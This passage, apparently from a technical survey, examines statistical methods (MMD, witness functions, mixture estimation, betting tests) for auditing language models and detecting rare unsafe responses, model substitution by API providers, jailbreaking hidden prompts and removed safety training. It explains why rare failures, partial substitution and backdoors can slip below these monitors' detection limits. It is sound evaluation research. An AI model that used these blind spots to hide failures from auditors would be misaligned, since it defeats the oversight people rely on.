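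Earlier studies may have overstated such scores because some prompts draw more unsafe responses than others. A classifier that saw only the prompt scored 0.68 to 0.73 on all of BeaverTails and 0.74 to 0.83 on PKU-SafeRLHF, but roughly 0.5 on the matched prompts. Aegis has no matched prompts, so its high scores may come partly from the prompts.

The study covers only the plain average with cosine similarity, which corresponds to an embedding with a linear kernel. A Gaussian kernel or a model of how safe responses vary might detect unusual responses better. But comparing a response with safe examples would still show only whether it is unusual, and harmless responses, such as a poem about a toaster, can be unusual too.

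### Ranking responses with a witness function

An evaluator who has a reference distribution can look for whatever the model produces too often. The witness function is the difference between the two embeddings,

w(y) = μ_model(y) − μ_reference(y).

The witness function w(y) equals the average similarity of a response y to the model's responses minus its average similarity to the reference responses. Apart from its scale, w is the function that defines the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the one that best separates the two distributions. An evaluator can compute w for every response, sort the responses by w and give those with the highest values to a human reader.

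This is an established way to inspect generative models. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016) recommends looking at the examples where the witness function is highest and lowest, and suggests that a kernel tuned to separate the two samples gives more informative peaks. *A Witness Two-Sample Test* (2021) proposes learning the witness function directly on one part of the data and testing it on the rest, because a function chosen to separate two samples will separate them somewhat even if they come from the same model. *Sample What You Say* (2026) uses the witness function as a training signal for language models. A model receives less reward for outcomes it produces too often and more for those it produces too rarely, until its outputs match a target distribution.

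Dorigo (2026), in *Localizing Global Discrepancies*, studies how well the witness function picks out single observations. The setting is particle physics, where a few unusual collisions hide among many ordinary ones, but the mathematics is the same. If a share ε of the model's responses are failures and the rest match the reference, then

w(y) = ε × (average similarity of y to failures − average similarity of y to safe responses).

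The failure rate ε only scales the witness function w, so an exact w would rank the responses in the same order however rare the failures were. With the similarities from the earlier sample-size example (0.9 among safe responses, 0.3 among failures and 0.1 between the two) and a failure rate of 1%, w averages 0.01 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.002 on failures and 0.01 × (0.1 − 0.9) = −0.008 on safe responses. The gap between these averages, 0.01, shrinks in proportion to ε, while MMD² shrinks in proportion to ε².

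A witness function estimated from data has sampling error, which does not shrink as failures become rarer. In one of Dorigo's simulations, 100 of 5,000 points came from the unusual source. The exact witness function had an average AUC of 0.935, and the estimated one had an average of 0.902, though its AUC dropped to 0.691 in one unlucky run. In a larger test on simulated collider data, with 772 signal events and about 121,000 ordinary ones, the AUC was 0.917.

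An AUC that high can still leave a reviewer with a lot to read, because it implies that about 10,000 ordinary events ranked above the average signal event. The top of the list would be more useful to a reviewer. The published figures imply that more than a third of the events above the cut-off that maximised Dorigo's measure of signal against background were signal. However, both samples contained more signal events than the √n limit, which is about 70 for the first and 350 for the second, so they do not show that ranking works below it.

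The witness function also can't find a failure that happens only once, because it responds only to groups of similar responses that are more common than in the reference. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains instructions for a nerve agent and the other 999 are refusals. The harmful response's average similarity is 0.1 both to the other responses and to a reference made of refusals, so w is 0. Including its similarity to itself would raise w by about 0.001, but the same would be true of any other strange response. Dorigo therefore recommends leaving each observation out of its own score, and confirmed that an extreme but isolated point then scores zero on average.

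A poor reference causes more trouble in practice. Dorigo warns that a systematic error in the reference can produce a coherent witness function that looks like a real signal. In the earlier example of a harmless change of tone, similarity was 0.9 among the new refusals and 0.6 between new and old. Each new refusal therefore has a w of about 0.3, while failures at a rate of 1% still have a w of about 0.002. Every harmless refusal would rank above every failure, and the reviewer would learn only that the tone had changed.

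Long response vectors add to the difficulty. Lloyd and Ghahramani, who introduced this use of the witness function in 2015, warned that the estimate works poorly in high dimensions and advised reducing the number of dimensions first. *Model Criticism in Latent Space* (2017) repeats both points. For text, reducing dimensions means choosing which features of a response to keep before knowing what the failures look like.

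### Estimating the share of failures

With examples of both safe responses and failures, an evaluator can estimate a failure rate without labelling any of the new model's responses. Let μ_S be the embedding of the safe examples, μ_F the embedding of the known failures, and μ̂ the estimated embedding of the new model's responses. The method looks for the blend of the two that lies closest to μ̂, which means choosing the share a that minimises

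‖μ̂ − (1 − a)μ_S − aμ_F‖².

Write D for μ_F − μ_S. The expression becomes

‖μ̂ − μ_S‖² − 2a⟨μ̂ − μ_S, D⟩ + a²‖D‖²,

and its derivative with respect to a is zero at

â = ⟨μ̂ − μ_S, D⟩ / ‖D‖².

Because the inner product of a function with μ̂ is the function's sample average, this equals

â = (1/n) Σ g(yᵢ), where g(y) = (D(y) − ⟨μ_S, D⟩) / ‖D‖².

The estimate is therefore still an average score, with the function g in place of the judge. This function averages exactly 0 on the safe examples and 1 on the known failures, and the evaluator learned it from those examples instead of writing a rubric.

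With the same similarities as before, ‖D‖² is 1 and ⟨μ_S, D⟩ is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. A response's score is therefore its average similarity to the known failures, minus its average similarity to the safe examples, plus 0.8. Suppose a new model's responses have an average similarity of 0.104 to the known failures and 0.884 to the safe examples. The estimated failure rate is 0.104 − 0.884 + 0.8 = 0.02, or 2%.

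In *Label Shift Quantification with Robustness Guarantees via Distribution Feature Matching*, Dussap, Blanchard and Chérief-Abdellatif (2023) analyse a version with any number of classes. Their error bound shrinks with the inverse square root of the sample sizes, so the √n limit applies to rare failures here too. With two classes, the bound is also inversely proportional to the distance between the class embeddings.

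The same paper shows that a well-known correction for imperfect classifiers is a special case. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) uses a classifier's known error rates to correct the class shares it reports. In the terms used here, the kernel equals 1 if the judge gives two responses the same verdict and 0 otherwise, and the formula for â reduces to

(share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

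For the earlier judge, with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a flagged share of 1.089% gives the true failure rate of (0.01089 − 0.01)/0.89 = 0.1%. But with 10,000 responses, the standard error is about 0.12 percentage points, larger than the rate itself. Dussap and colleagues note that the correction often returns negative shares when classes are small, so they constrain the shares to be positive. This constraint makes the estimates look sensible but does not reduce the underlying sampling noise.

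### When the blend no longer fits

The calculation assumes that only the proportions change from one model to the next. Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, illustrates this assumption with an epidemic in which more patients are ill than before but the symptoms are the same. Updating a language model usually also changes what its safe and failing responses look like. For example, a new model might never fail but phrase its refusals differently, so that their average similarity to the safe examples is 0.85 instead of 0.9. The formula would then give 0.1 − 0.85 + 0.8 = 0.05, and the evaluator would wrongly report a failure rate of 5%.

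New kinds of failure can distort the estimate in either direction, depending on what they resemble. In the same example, a new failure with a similarity of 0.1 to both sets of examples scores 0.8, mainly because it doesn't look like a refusal, so the estimate counts it as most of a failure. A polite refusal with a dangerous paragraph in the middle might have a similarity of 0.88 to the safe examples and 0.12 to the failures. It would score 0.04, so twenty-five such responses would count as one failure.

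When the kernel gives safe responses and failures high similarity to each other, small errors in the average similarities cause large errors in the estimated failure rate. Suppose the average similarity is 0.9 among safe responses, 0.84 among failures and 0.85 between the two. Then ‖D‖² is 0.04, and every error is multiplied by 25. A drift of 0.01 in the new model's average similarity to safe examples would change the estimated failure rate by 25 percentage points, compared with one point before.

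Two methods offer partial remedies for unknown failures. Dussap and colleagues allow the shares of the known classes to add up to less than 1. If 3% of responses resemble neither the safe examples nor the known failures, the shares add up to about 97%, and the evaluator can infer from the missing 3% that something new is present. This works well only when the new responses have almost no similarity to either class. Lecestre points out that the robustness guarantee covers only one type of contamination, and proves a stronger one for a maximum-likelihood method, whose performance depends on how much contamination there is and not on what it looks like. That protection is limited for rare failures, because 0.5% of odd but harmless responses could still cause an error larger than a true failure rate of 0.1%.

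### Examples of only one class

An evaluator may have examples of safe responses but none of failures, perhaps because nobody has yet seen this model fail. The evaluator cannot determine the failure rate without a further assumption. Suppose 90% of a model's responses are distributed exactly like the safe examples and 10% are not. The failure rate could be 10%, or 20% if half of the failures are distributed like the safe examples.

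The usual assumption is irreducibility. *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari, 2016) states it for a mixture of a known and an unknown component, where the unknown component must not itself be a mixture that contains some of the known one. Here it means that no portion of the failures is distributed like the safe responses. If the true failure rate is 1% and 30% of the failures have text embeddings distributed like those of safe responses, this method can recover a failure rate of at most 0.7%.

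Under this assumption, the failure rate follows from a search:

1. Guess the share of safe responses.
2. Subtract that share of the safe embedding from the model's embedding and rescale what remains.
3. Check whether the remainder could be the embedding of a probability distribution.

If the guessed share is too high, subtracting it removes more of some kinds of response than the model produced. The remainder then contains negative amounts of them and is not a valid embedding. The estimate is the highest share that leaves a valid remainder. In practice, the remainder is never exactly valid because of sampling error, so Ramaswamy and colleagues stop when its distance from the nearest valid embedding, or the rate at which that distance grows, exceeds a threshold.

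They prove that the error falls as 1/√n if some function in the kernel's space reaches its minimum on the failures and is clearly higher on the safe responses. A flat refusal that no failure resembles would make such a function possible. But their theorem requires a sample size that grows as 1/ε², where ε is the failure rate. Even with generous separation, a guarantee at 95% confidence needs about 250,000 responses when the failure rate is 5% and about 630 million when it is 0.1%. These sample sizes are sufficient, and the method may work with smaller ones, but the rapid growth is what we would expect from the √n limit.

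The method can also use known failures instead of safe examples. The required sample size then no longer grows sharply as failures become rarer, although the error still falls only as 1/√n. This version instead requires that no portion of the remaining responses be distributed like the known failures. It would group any new kind of failure with the safe responses in the remainder.

Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre (2026), in *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data*, add a second source of information: an older group of unlabelled responses for which the overall share of each class is known. For example, people might have audited a sample of the previous model's responses and found a failure rate of ε_old. In terms of failures, their estimate is

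ε_new = ε_old × ⟨μ_old − μ_S, μ_new − μ_S⟩ / ‖μ_old − μ_S‖².

The formula requires no labelled failures. It takes the old model's displacement from the safe examples as the direction of failure, then measures how far the new model is from them in that direction. If the old model failed 5% of the time and the new one is two-fifths as far away, the new failure rate is 2%.

This works best when failures are common, as with the unlabelled pools in Kadadekar's tests. Mielniczuk and colleagues give a calculable error bound. With an old failure rate of 5%, an MMD of 1 between safe responses and failures, and 10,000 responses in each sample, the bound at 95% confidence is about 160 percentage points, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 100. Their estimator matched or beat its competitors on 11 datasets of images, tables and synthetic points, so it does better in practice than in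 the worst case. But their illustrations use class shares between 20% and 80%, and none of the datasets consists of language-model responses.

### Learning from labels on whole models

Sometimes the only trustworthy labels belong to groups. An evaluator may know which of several models has a fault without knowing which responses show it. Distribution regression learns from such labels, as in the example of patients and blood tests. It turns each group of responses into an estimated embedding μ̂ᵢ, compares the embeddings with a second kernel K, and fits a rule that predicts a group's label from its embedding. For numerical labels such as a known failure rate, the standard method is kernel ridge regression, which predicts

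f(μ̂) = Σ αᵢ K(μ̂ᵢ, μ̂)

for a new group, with weights αᵢ that fit the known labels while penalising complicated rules.

If K is the inner product of the embeddings (the set kernel), the prediction is the average of h(y) over the new group's responses, where h = Σ αᵢμ̂ᵢ. Regression on group labels therefore gives a score for each response, and the evaluator can sort responses by h to see which contributed most to a high prediction. A Gaussian K allows more complicated rules, but its prediction doesn't split into a sum over responses.

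Fiedler (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Distributional Classification*, analyses support vector machines, which can assign labels such as "faulty" and "sound" by looking for a boundary between two classes of embeddings. Under suitable conditions, their error approaches the lowest possible as the number of groups and the number of samples per group both grow. Fiedler also gives rates for this convergence and mentions the use of a classifier to detect an irregular heartbeat from electrocardiogram measurements.

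The computation can be slow because comparing two groups means comparing every member of one with every member of the other. For 500 groups of 1,000 responses, a direct calculation needs about 250 billion kernel values. Wang, Liu and Ding (2026), in *Scalable and Adaptive Distribution Regression via Random Features*, summarise each group by the average of a limited number of random features. They show how many features are enough to keep the same order of error bound for the set kernel, and they report large reductions in computation with competitive accuracy across 41 real datasets.

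Finding enough labelled groups is harder. A medical study can recruit thousands of patients, but an evaluator may have only ten models, five of them known to be faulty. Models differ in many harmless ways, including length, tone and formatting. If 1,000 unrelated traits each divided the ten models five and five at random, about eight of them would separate the faulty models from the sound ones perfectly. The regression cannot distinguish the real fault from these coincidences. More responses from each model would not help, because there would still be only ten labels.

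If the evaluator created the faulty models by training them to misbehave, the regression may learn side effects of that training, such as a slight change in vocabulary, and miss a model that developed the same fault in another way. A rare fault may also be absent from the sampled responses even though the group is labeled "faulty".

### Checking the judge instead

An evaluator can also use models with known differences to check whether an existing judge works, rather than to train a new score. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for organisations that must compare models before a labelled safety test exists for their language or sector. Its example is a Norwegian public agency choosing a model to run locally.

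In SimpleAudit, one model plays the user and probes the model under test over several turns. A judge then reads the conversation and grades its severity on a five-point scale, and the system converts the grade to a score from 0 to 100. Three checks take the place of agreement with true labels.

The first check is whether the scores separate models that should differ. Gautam and colleagues compared ordinary models with "abliterated" versions, which have similar abilities but no longer tend to refuse. With the more capable local models as judge and prober, the AUC was at least 0.89 for every size of model tested, and often close to 1.

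The second check is whether the scores depend mainly on the model under test. The researchers varied the tested model, the prober and the judge, and calculated a partial η² for each, which compares the variation due to that factor with the unexplained variation. The tested model had the largest effect (0.52), but the prober (0.28) and the judge (0.25) clearly mattered too.

The third check measures stability. For ordinary models, the score differed from the ten-run average by a mean of 8.3 points when computed from one run and 0.9 points when computed from nine.

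A judge can pass these checks and still overlook severe failures. Gautam and colleagues therefore counted how often local judges gave a mild grade to conversations that GPT-5, their strongest judge, had rated high or critical severity. The smallest judge did so 44% of the time. The two largest local judges did so about 10% of the time, compared with 4% when GPT-5 graded the material again. GPT-5 can also be wrong, so these figures leave out any failures that it missed too.

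Passing the checks is also much easier than finding tail failures. Removing a model's refusals changes its behaviour on nearly every dangerous request, and a judge that detects this change may still miss one bad response in 1,000. The validation used only eight scenarios. Gautam and colleagues say that passing shows the instrument responds to the tested model, and that experts must still decide whether the scenarios represent the real risks.

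Gautam and colleagues then used 36 Norwegian scenarios to compare two families of models, Borealis and Gemma 3. The largest Borealis model scored 6 points higher than the Gemma model of the same size and had a lower rate of critical failures (15.3% against 22.8%). In the language category, though, Borealis had the higher rate of critical failures at three of the four sizes. They recommend reporting the scores together with critical-failure rates, differences by category, uncertainty, and the names of the judge and prober. An evaluator could apply the same three checks to a witness ranking or a mixture estimate, since none of the checks requires labeled responses.

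## Experiments that compare language models by their response distributions

Researchers have used the MMD and related distances to check whether a company serves the language model it advertises, to map how models resemble one another, and to detect when an update has changed a model's behaviour. In most of these experiments, the change affects a large share of the responses. None of them measured how often the distance revealed rare harmful responses that had been deliberately planted, so they show that these methods are sensitive to overall change, but not that they detect tail failures.

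### Which model is an API serving?

Many companies rent out open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, through an API, an interface that returns responses but hides the model. A provider can save money by quantizing the model (storing its weights at lower numerical precision), which changes the responses slightly. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) presents a two-sample test for such changes. The auditor collects responses from the API and from a copy of the published weights, then computes the MMD with the prompt-matching kernel, which compares only responses to the same prompt.

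Gao and colleagues ran simulations with 25 prompts at a time, each a 100-character fragment of Wikipedia in one of five languages. The models continued each fragment for up to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). With an average of ten responses per prompt from each model and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best kernel had a median power (the probability of an alarm when the models really differ) of 77.4%. The altered models included quantized versions and versions with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text. Power was much lower for models with weights stored at half precision (16 bits instead of 32), and Gao and colleagues suggest that their kernel does not capture whatever differences remain.

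The test also detected fine-tuning, or further training, more than half the time after Llama 3 8B had gone once through 1,000 extra examples. This was true even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were still fragments of Wikipedia. A developer could use such a test to learn that a narrow update has had wider effects.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints (a particular model at a particular provider) and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B had an estimated MMD of 0.03 from the published weights, about the distance between Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

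One of their results supports the idea that a score discards information that the distribution of responses contains. On a set of programming problems, the MMD between two endpoints explained about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. In some cases, the MMD was large even though both endpoints solved fewer than 10% of the problems. For example, one endpoint wrote plausible but incorrect code while the other produced gibberish. These failures would count the same in an average score.

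However, the experiment included no dangerous requests. A 1% failure rate in a typical run of 250 responses would have meant only two or three failures, well below √250 (about 16).

### Why complete kernels did worse

Gao and colleagues compared three kernels for strings:

| Kernel | Similarity of two responses | Characteristic? |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 1 if they are identical, otherwise 0 | Yes |
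| All-substrings | For every possible string, the number of times it appears in one response multiplied by the number in the other, all added up | Yes |
| Hamming | The number of positions at which both have the same token | No |

With enough samples, either characteristic kernel can detect any difference between two models' response distributions. The Hamming kernel reached high power with the fewest samples, although there are some differences it cannot detect with any number of samples.

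The one-hot kernel fails because long responses rarely repeat. With 250 responses from each model spread over 25 prompts, there are about 5,000 pairs of responses to the same prompt. If two 50-token responses have a 1 in 100,000 chance of being identical, about 95% of experiments will contain no identical pair. In those experiments, the estimated MMD² is zero whether or not the models differ.

The all-substrings kernel avoids this problem because short phrases do recur. But it has a separate feature for every possible phrase, and most phrases appear once or never in a few hundred responses. The features for these rare phrases probably add more sampling noise than evidence.

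The Hamming embedding lists how often each token appears at each position, but not which tokens appear together. Suppose a user asks about two cleaning products that produce a toxic gas when combined. One model replies "Never mix" half the time and "Always separate" the other half. Another replies "Always mix" or "Never separate", each half the time. Each word appears at each position as often in one model's replies as in the other's, so the safe model and the dangerous one have the same embedding.

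The Hamming kernel can also exaggerate harmless differences. If a model adds "Sorry" to the start of an otherwise unchanged refusal, every later word moves by one position, and the similarity between the old and new refusals can fall to zero. The kernel works well for Gao and colleagues because quantization, watermarks and fine-tuning alter wording throughout a response.

Different models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers had to compare models using characters instead. This lowered the test's power to 7% for an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B and 32% for a watermarked version, although the test still detected a 4-bit version every time. It also distinguished every pair of different models with 100% power, except for some pairs within the Llama family.

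An exact-match kernel can work well when there are few possible responses. *AgentProv* (2026) uses one to audit providers of AI agents by comparing which tool each agent chooses in a fixed set of situations. The embedding is a table of how often the agent chooses each tool in each situation, and MMD² is the sum of the squared differences between two such tables. If an agent moved 1% of its choices in one situation from a safe tool to a dangerous one, that situation would add only 0.01² + 0.01² = 0.0002 to MMD² before averaging. But an evaluator could read the frequency of the dangerous choice directly from the table.

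### When only some of the responses change

A dishonest provider can make substitution harder to detect by using the cheaper model for only some requests. This is mathematically the same as a model that sometimes fails, with the cheaper model's responses in place of the failures. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* with the Hamming kernel, 25 Wikipedia prompts and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. They replaced from 0% to 100% of each model's responses, in steps of 20 percentage points, with responses from its 8-bit version.

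When 20% of the responses came from the 8-bit version, the test did little better than chance. The earlier mixture formula predicts this, since at a 20% share MMD² is 4% of its full value. The failure rates that matter in safety evaluation are usually far below 20%. But dangerous instructions differ from refusals much more than 8-bit responses differ from full-precision ones, so the result does not give a minimum detectable failure rate.

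For smaller models, Cai and colleagues found that power stayed below 20% even when every response came from the quantized version. This is much lower than Gao and colleagues' headline figure, but close to their result for the 8-bit Llama 3.1 8B when they compared characters.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposed an alternative that needs only one API response per prompt. The auditor samples many responses to the same prompt from a trusted local copy of the model. The auditor scores these responses and the API's response by how highly the local copy ranks their tokens among the possible next tokens, then finds where the API's score falls among the local scores. If both models are the same, the API's score is equally likely to fall anywhere from lowest to highest, so its positions across many prompts should be evenly spread.

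Their experiments include a hidden system prompt that jailbreaks the model, a change clearly relevant to safety. They report that the rank test had more power than the MMD in every setting, including when only some responses came from the altered model. However, the test uses queries designed to resemble ordinary traffic, so it can detect that a hidden instruction has affected everyday responses without eliciting any harmful ones.

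The rank test has the same difficulty detecting rare failures. If a share ε of responses changes, the proportion of positions below any point changes by at most ε. Zhu and colleagues test for uneven positions with the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which adds up squared differences across the whole range. Failures must therefore make up roughly 1/√n of the responses before the statistic clearly exceeds its sampling noise.

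*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* compares a batch of incoming prompts, in which ordinary traffic heavily dilutes the attacks, with a reference batch that contains no attacks. It compares the model's hidden states, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The method learns which features of these states separate the batches, then uses them to locate the attacks. On a collection of jailbreaks, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests.

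This fits the earlier evidence that a learned kernel can detect smaller changes than a fixed one. But the method is used to detect attacks in prompts, so it does not show whether the model's responses are failures. A model may refuse an attack or give a dangerous response to a prompt that looks ordinary.

### One response from each of 32 models

In *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) compared models on a much larger set of prompts without labelling any responses. They gave 10,000 prompts from 13 public benchmarks to 32 models from six families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model produced one response per prompt, and a text encoder turned each response into a vector of 4,096 numbers. To compare two models, the researchers measured the distance between their vectors on each prompt and averaged the distances over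 all prompts.

In the resulting map, 21 of the 32 models had a nearest neighbour from their own family. GPT-2, from 2019, was far from all the other models, and newer models tended to be closer to models from other families than older models were. The distances contain information that benchmark scores leave out, but the prompts mostly tested knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and none tested for harmful behaviour.

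Using one response per prompt also changes what the distance measures. If φ(Y) and φ(Z) are the features of single responses from models P and Q, then

E‖φ(Y) − φ(Z)‖² = MMD² + v_P + v_Q,

where v_P and v_Q measure how much each model's responses vary. Suppose a model always refuses a prompt and its refusals have an average similarity of 0.9. The expected squared distance between two of its own responses is then 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, although the MMD between the model and itself is zero.

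In the earlier example, an update makes the model give dangerous instructions 10% of the time, and these have a similarity of 0.1 to the refusals. The average similarity between old and new responses becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the expected squared distance rises from 0.2 to 0.36. But a harmless rewording that lowered the average similarity to 0.82 would produce the same distance. An evaluator needs repeated responses to tell whether a model has become more variable or has changed in the same way every time. Qiao and colleagues used unsquared distances between response vectors, so the exact formula differs, but they acknowledge that their distances include this chance variation.

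### Tokens are not repeated responses

To check their results, Qiao and colleagues repeated the comparison with an MMD. They treated the tokens in each response as a sample, computed a vector for each token, and measured the squared MMD between two models' sets of tokens on each prompt. Over all 496 pairs of models, the average squared MMD had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the original distance. Both methods gave the same nearest neighbour for 28 of the 32 models.

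Comparing the tokens of individual responses uses the same formula as comparing sets of responses, but the embedding of one response's tokens describes only that response, while μₓ describes the distribution of responses that a model might give to prompt x. A response of 1,000 tokens is still one observation of how the model answers the prompt. If the model fails on a prompt 10% of the time, there is a 90% chance that the sampled response is safe and its tokens contain no evidence of the failure. Otherwise, all the tokens come from a failure, and the model appears to fail on that prompt every time.

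Collecting more responses would not fully solve this problem if the evaluator pooled their tokens. For example, one model might always write a refusal followed by a dangerous recipe, while another writes only the refusal half the time and only the recipe the other half. Their pooled tokens could be almost identical, although only the second model ever gives a safe response.

*Open CDLM* (2026), a benchmark for language models that generate text by diffusion, summarises each text by the distribution of its token vectors and by its final token vector. It applies a Gaussian kernel to these summaries, so the MMD compares collections of whole texts rather than collections of tokens. The benchmark uses this distance to compare generated texts with real ones, without matching them by prompt, but an evaluator could apply the same method to repeated responses to one prompt.

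Token-level comparisons also depend on length. Qiao and colleagues include each token's similarity to itself, which is always 1. If pairs of different tokens in a response have an average similarity of 0.5, this raises the average within the response by 0.5 divided by the number of tokens. The increase is 0.05 for a 10-token refusal but about 0.007 for a 74-token response, the median length in their data. Very short refusals may therefore appear more distant from other responses than they should. They conclude from the high rank correlation that this bias did not materially affect their ranking of model pairs. It could matter more in a safety evaluation, where short refusals often have to be compared with long instructions.

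### Averaging the response vectors

Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues (2026), in *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models*, study data kernel perspective space, a method that uses repeated responses. For each model and prompt, it averages the vectors of r responses. The squared distance between two models is the mean, over the m prompts, of the squared distance between their average vectors. Multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of distances into a map, then gives each model a position in a space with a few dimensions.

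This is effectively the average per-prompt MMD² with a linear kernel, so it retains only the mean response vector for each prompt. Suppose an encoder places an evasive response halfway between a refusal and full compliance. A model that is always evasive would then have the same average as one that refuses half the time and complies the other half.

Acharyya and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the estimated table of distances. For a fixed number of models, with m prompts and r responses per prompt, the bound's main term is proportional to 1/√(mr), so an evaluator can halve that term by using four times as many prompts or four times as many responses per prompt. More responses improve the estimate of the mean vector but cannot recover the variation that the mean discards. The mapping step probably hides rare failures further because it keeps the directions in which the models differ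 most, so a model that differs from the others on only one prompt in thousands would barely move on the map.

### Repeated responses to one prompt

*MMD-Flagger* (2025) looks for hallucinations by using the MMD to compare a response with others that the model gives to the same prompt at a chosen temperature. The method can examine a single response, in which case the MMD depends mainly on how similar that response is to the others. This could help find an isolated dangerous response among refusals, but it would also flag a harmless response that was unusual. It would miss dangerous instructions if the model gave the same ones every time, because no response would stand out.

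In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) compare a model's responses before and after a change to the prompt. They compute similarities among the original responses and between the original and new ones. They then use a permutation test to check whether these two sets of similarities differ more than chance would explain.

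In their main example, they ask a medical question and add an instruction to act in a particular role. They expected medical roles, such as doctor or nurse, to leave the responses largely unchanged, and roles such as comedian or child to change them. With GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the medical roles had a significant effect, while several of the other roles did.

This result depends on the text encoder. The researchers repeated the experiment with four encoders. The table shows the size of the effect for four of the eight roles, and an asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

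| Assigned role | Ada | Jasper | Stella | Kalm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.21 | 0.07* | 0.07* | 0.03* |
| Robot from the future | 0.26* | 0.04* | 0.04* | 0.05* |
| Comedian | 0.24 | 0.36* | 0.31* | 0.23* |
| Child | 0.33* | 0.48* | 0.41* | 0.35* |

None of the four medical roles had a significant effect with the Ada encoder, although all eight roles did with each of the other three encoders. Rauba and colleagues emphasise that the comedian and child roles consistently had large effects with those three. But the robot role had a smaller effect than the doctor role with both Jasper and Stella, so the order of the roles was not fully stable either.

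The results also depended on the distance and the prompt length. Only two roles had significant effects in this comparison with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the researchers' default, but all eight did with the energy distance, a close relative of the MMD. No role had a significant effect when the prompts contained 800 or 900 tokens. An evaluation report based on such a test would need to state the encoder, the distance and the prompt length, because changing any of them could reverse the result.

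The researchers tested whether a role instruction had changed the meaning of the responses in general. Such an instruction can affect every response, so the changes in this study were not rare harms.

### Tolerating harmless changes

With enough responses, a test will detect differences that don't matter to users. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician RA Fisher was great and allowed only "yes" or "no". They collected 168,700 responses to each version of the question, and about 87.0% were "yes" when the name was written "RA Fisher", compared with 94.8% for "R.A. Fisher". The difference is real, but almost any user would consider the two questions equivalent.

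To solve this, they collect many harmless rewordings and estimate the share of yes answers for each. The test flags a new question only if its share differs from every one of these shares by more than a threshold. In their experiments, the test largely stopped reacting to the added full stops. It still detected a change from "statistician" to "eugenicist" and, with enough responses, to "geneticist".

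This tolerance makes the method poorly suited to finding rare failures. In one example with a budget of five million responses, the method chose 26 rewordings, about 192,000 responses to each, and a threshold of 8.5 percentage points. If "yes" meant a dangerous response and none of the rewordings ever produced one, the method would not flag a new prompt that did so 5% of the time. The full experiment required about 20 million model calls, which took roughly 100 hours on one processor and cost about $200. The method also handles only questions with two possible answers so far, whereas safety evaluations usually involve free text.

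### Detecting a change in toxicity

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) compares distributions of scores instead of distributions of text. A scoring system rates the toxicity of each response from 0 to 1, and the test checks whether a model's scores have changed since an earlier version. Like the MMD, the test's distance is the largest difference between the two versions' averages for any function in a class. A small neural network supplies the functions, which take only the score as input.

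The test works like a series of bets by an imaginary bettor who starts with one dollar. For each prompt, the network produces a function f based on what it has learned from earlier prompts. The bettor's wealth is then multiplied by 1 + f(b) − f(b'), where b is the score of the old model's response and b' is the score of the new model's. When the models behave identically, no betting strategy makes money on average. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 dollars. The evaluator can check after every prompt and stop as soon as this happens.

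The researchers fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to remove their safety training. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of the changes even for the versions of Llama 3 8B that had changed least, and its false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. They also trained Llama 3 on unrelated tasks. The most toxic of the resulting versions was trained on a mixture of describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, and it was more toxic than a version that someone else had deliberately trained to refuse less. A developer might not have thought to test for toxicity after such an update.

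In principle, this betting method can avoid the √n limit. The values of f lie between −½ and ½, so one prompt can almost double the bettor's wealth. Suppose the new model occasionally gives an extremely toxic response, the old model never does, and the network has learned to bet on this difference and ignore ordinary variation. Each failure then nearly doubles the wealth, while other prompts leave it unchanged. Five failures are enough to raise the alarm, whether they occur among 100 prompts or 100,000. However, the network must first see some failures to learn this bet, and the scoring system must recognise them.

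A tolerance for small changes removes this advantage. Richter and colleagues let the evaluator choose a distance ε that should not cause an alarm, and the test enforces it by dividing the wealth by exp(ε) at every prompt. In one experiment, they set ε to about 0.0038, the distance produced by changing only the model's sampling settings. At that value, the wealth halves about every 182 prompts. A failure can at most double it, so failures rarer than about one in 182 prompts will seldom cause an alarm, however toxic they are.

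Richter and colleagues state that their test is not designed to detect highly isolated changes such as backdoors, which may not appear in general testing. Removing a model's safety training, by contrast, affects responses to many prompts at once.

### What the text encoder responds to

The choice of encoder mattered little in the study by Qiao and colleagues. They re-encoded all 320,000 responses with three other encoders, the smallest of which was 73 times smaller than the original. The new distances between models had rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.93 with the old ones. GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 72B were the two outliers with every encoder.

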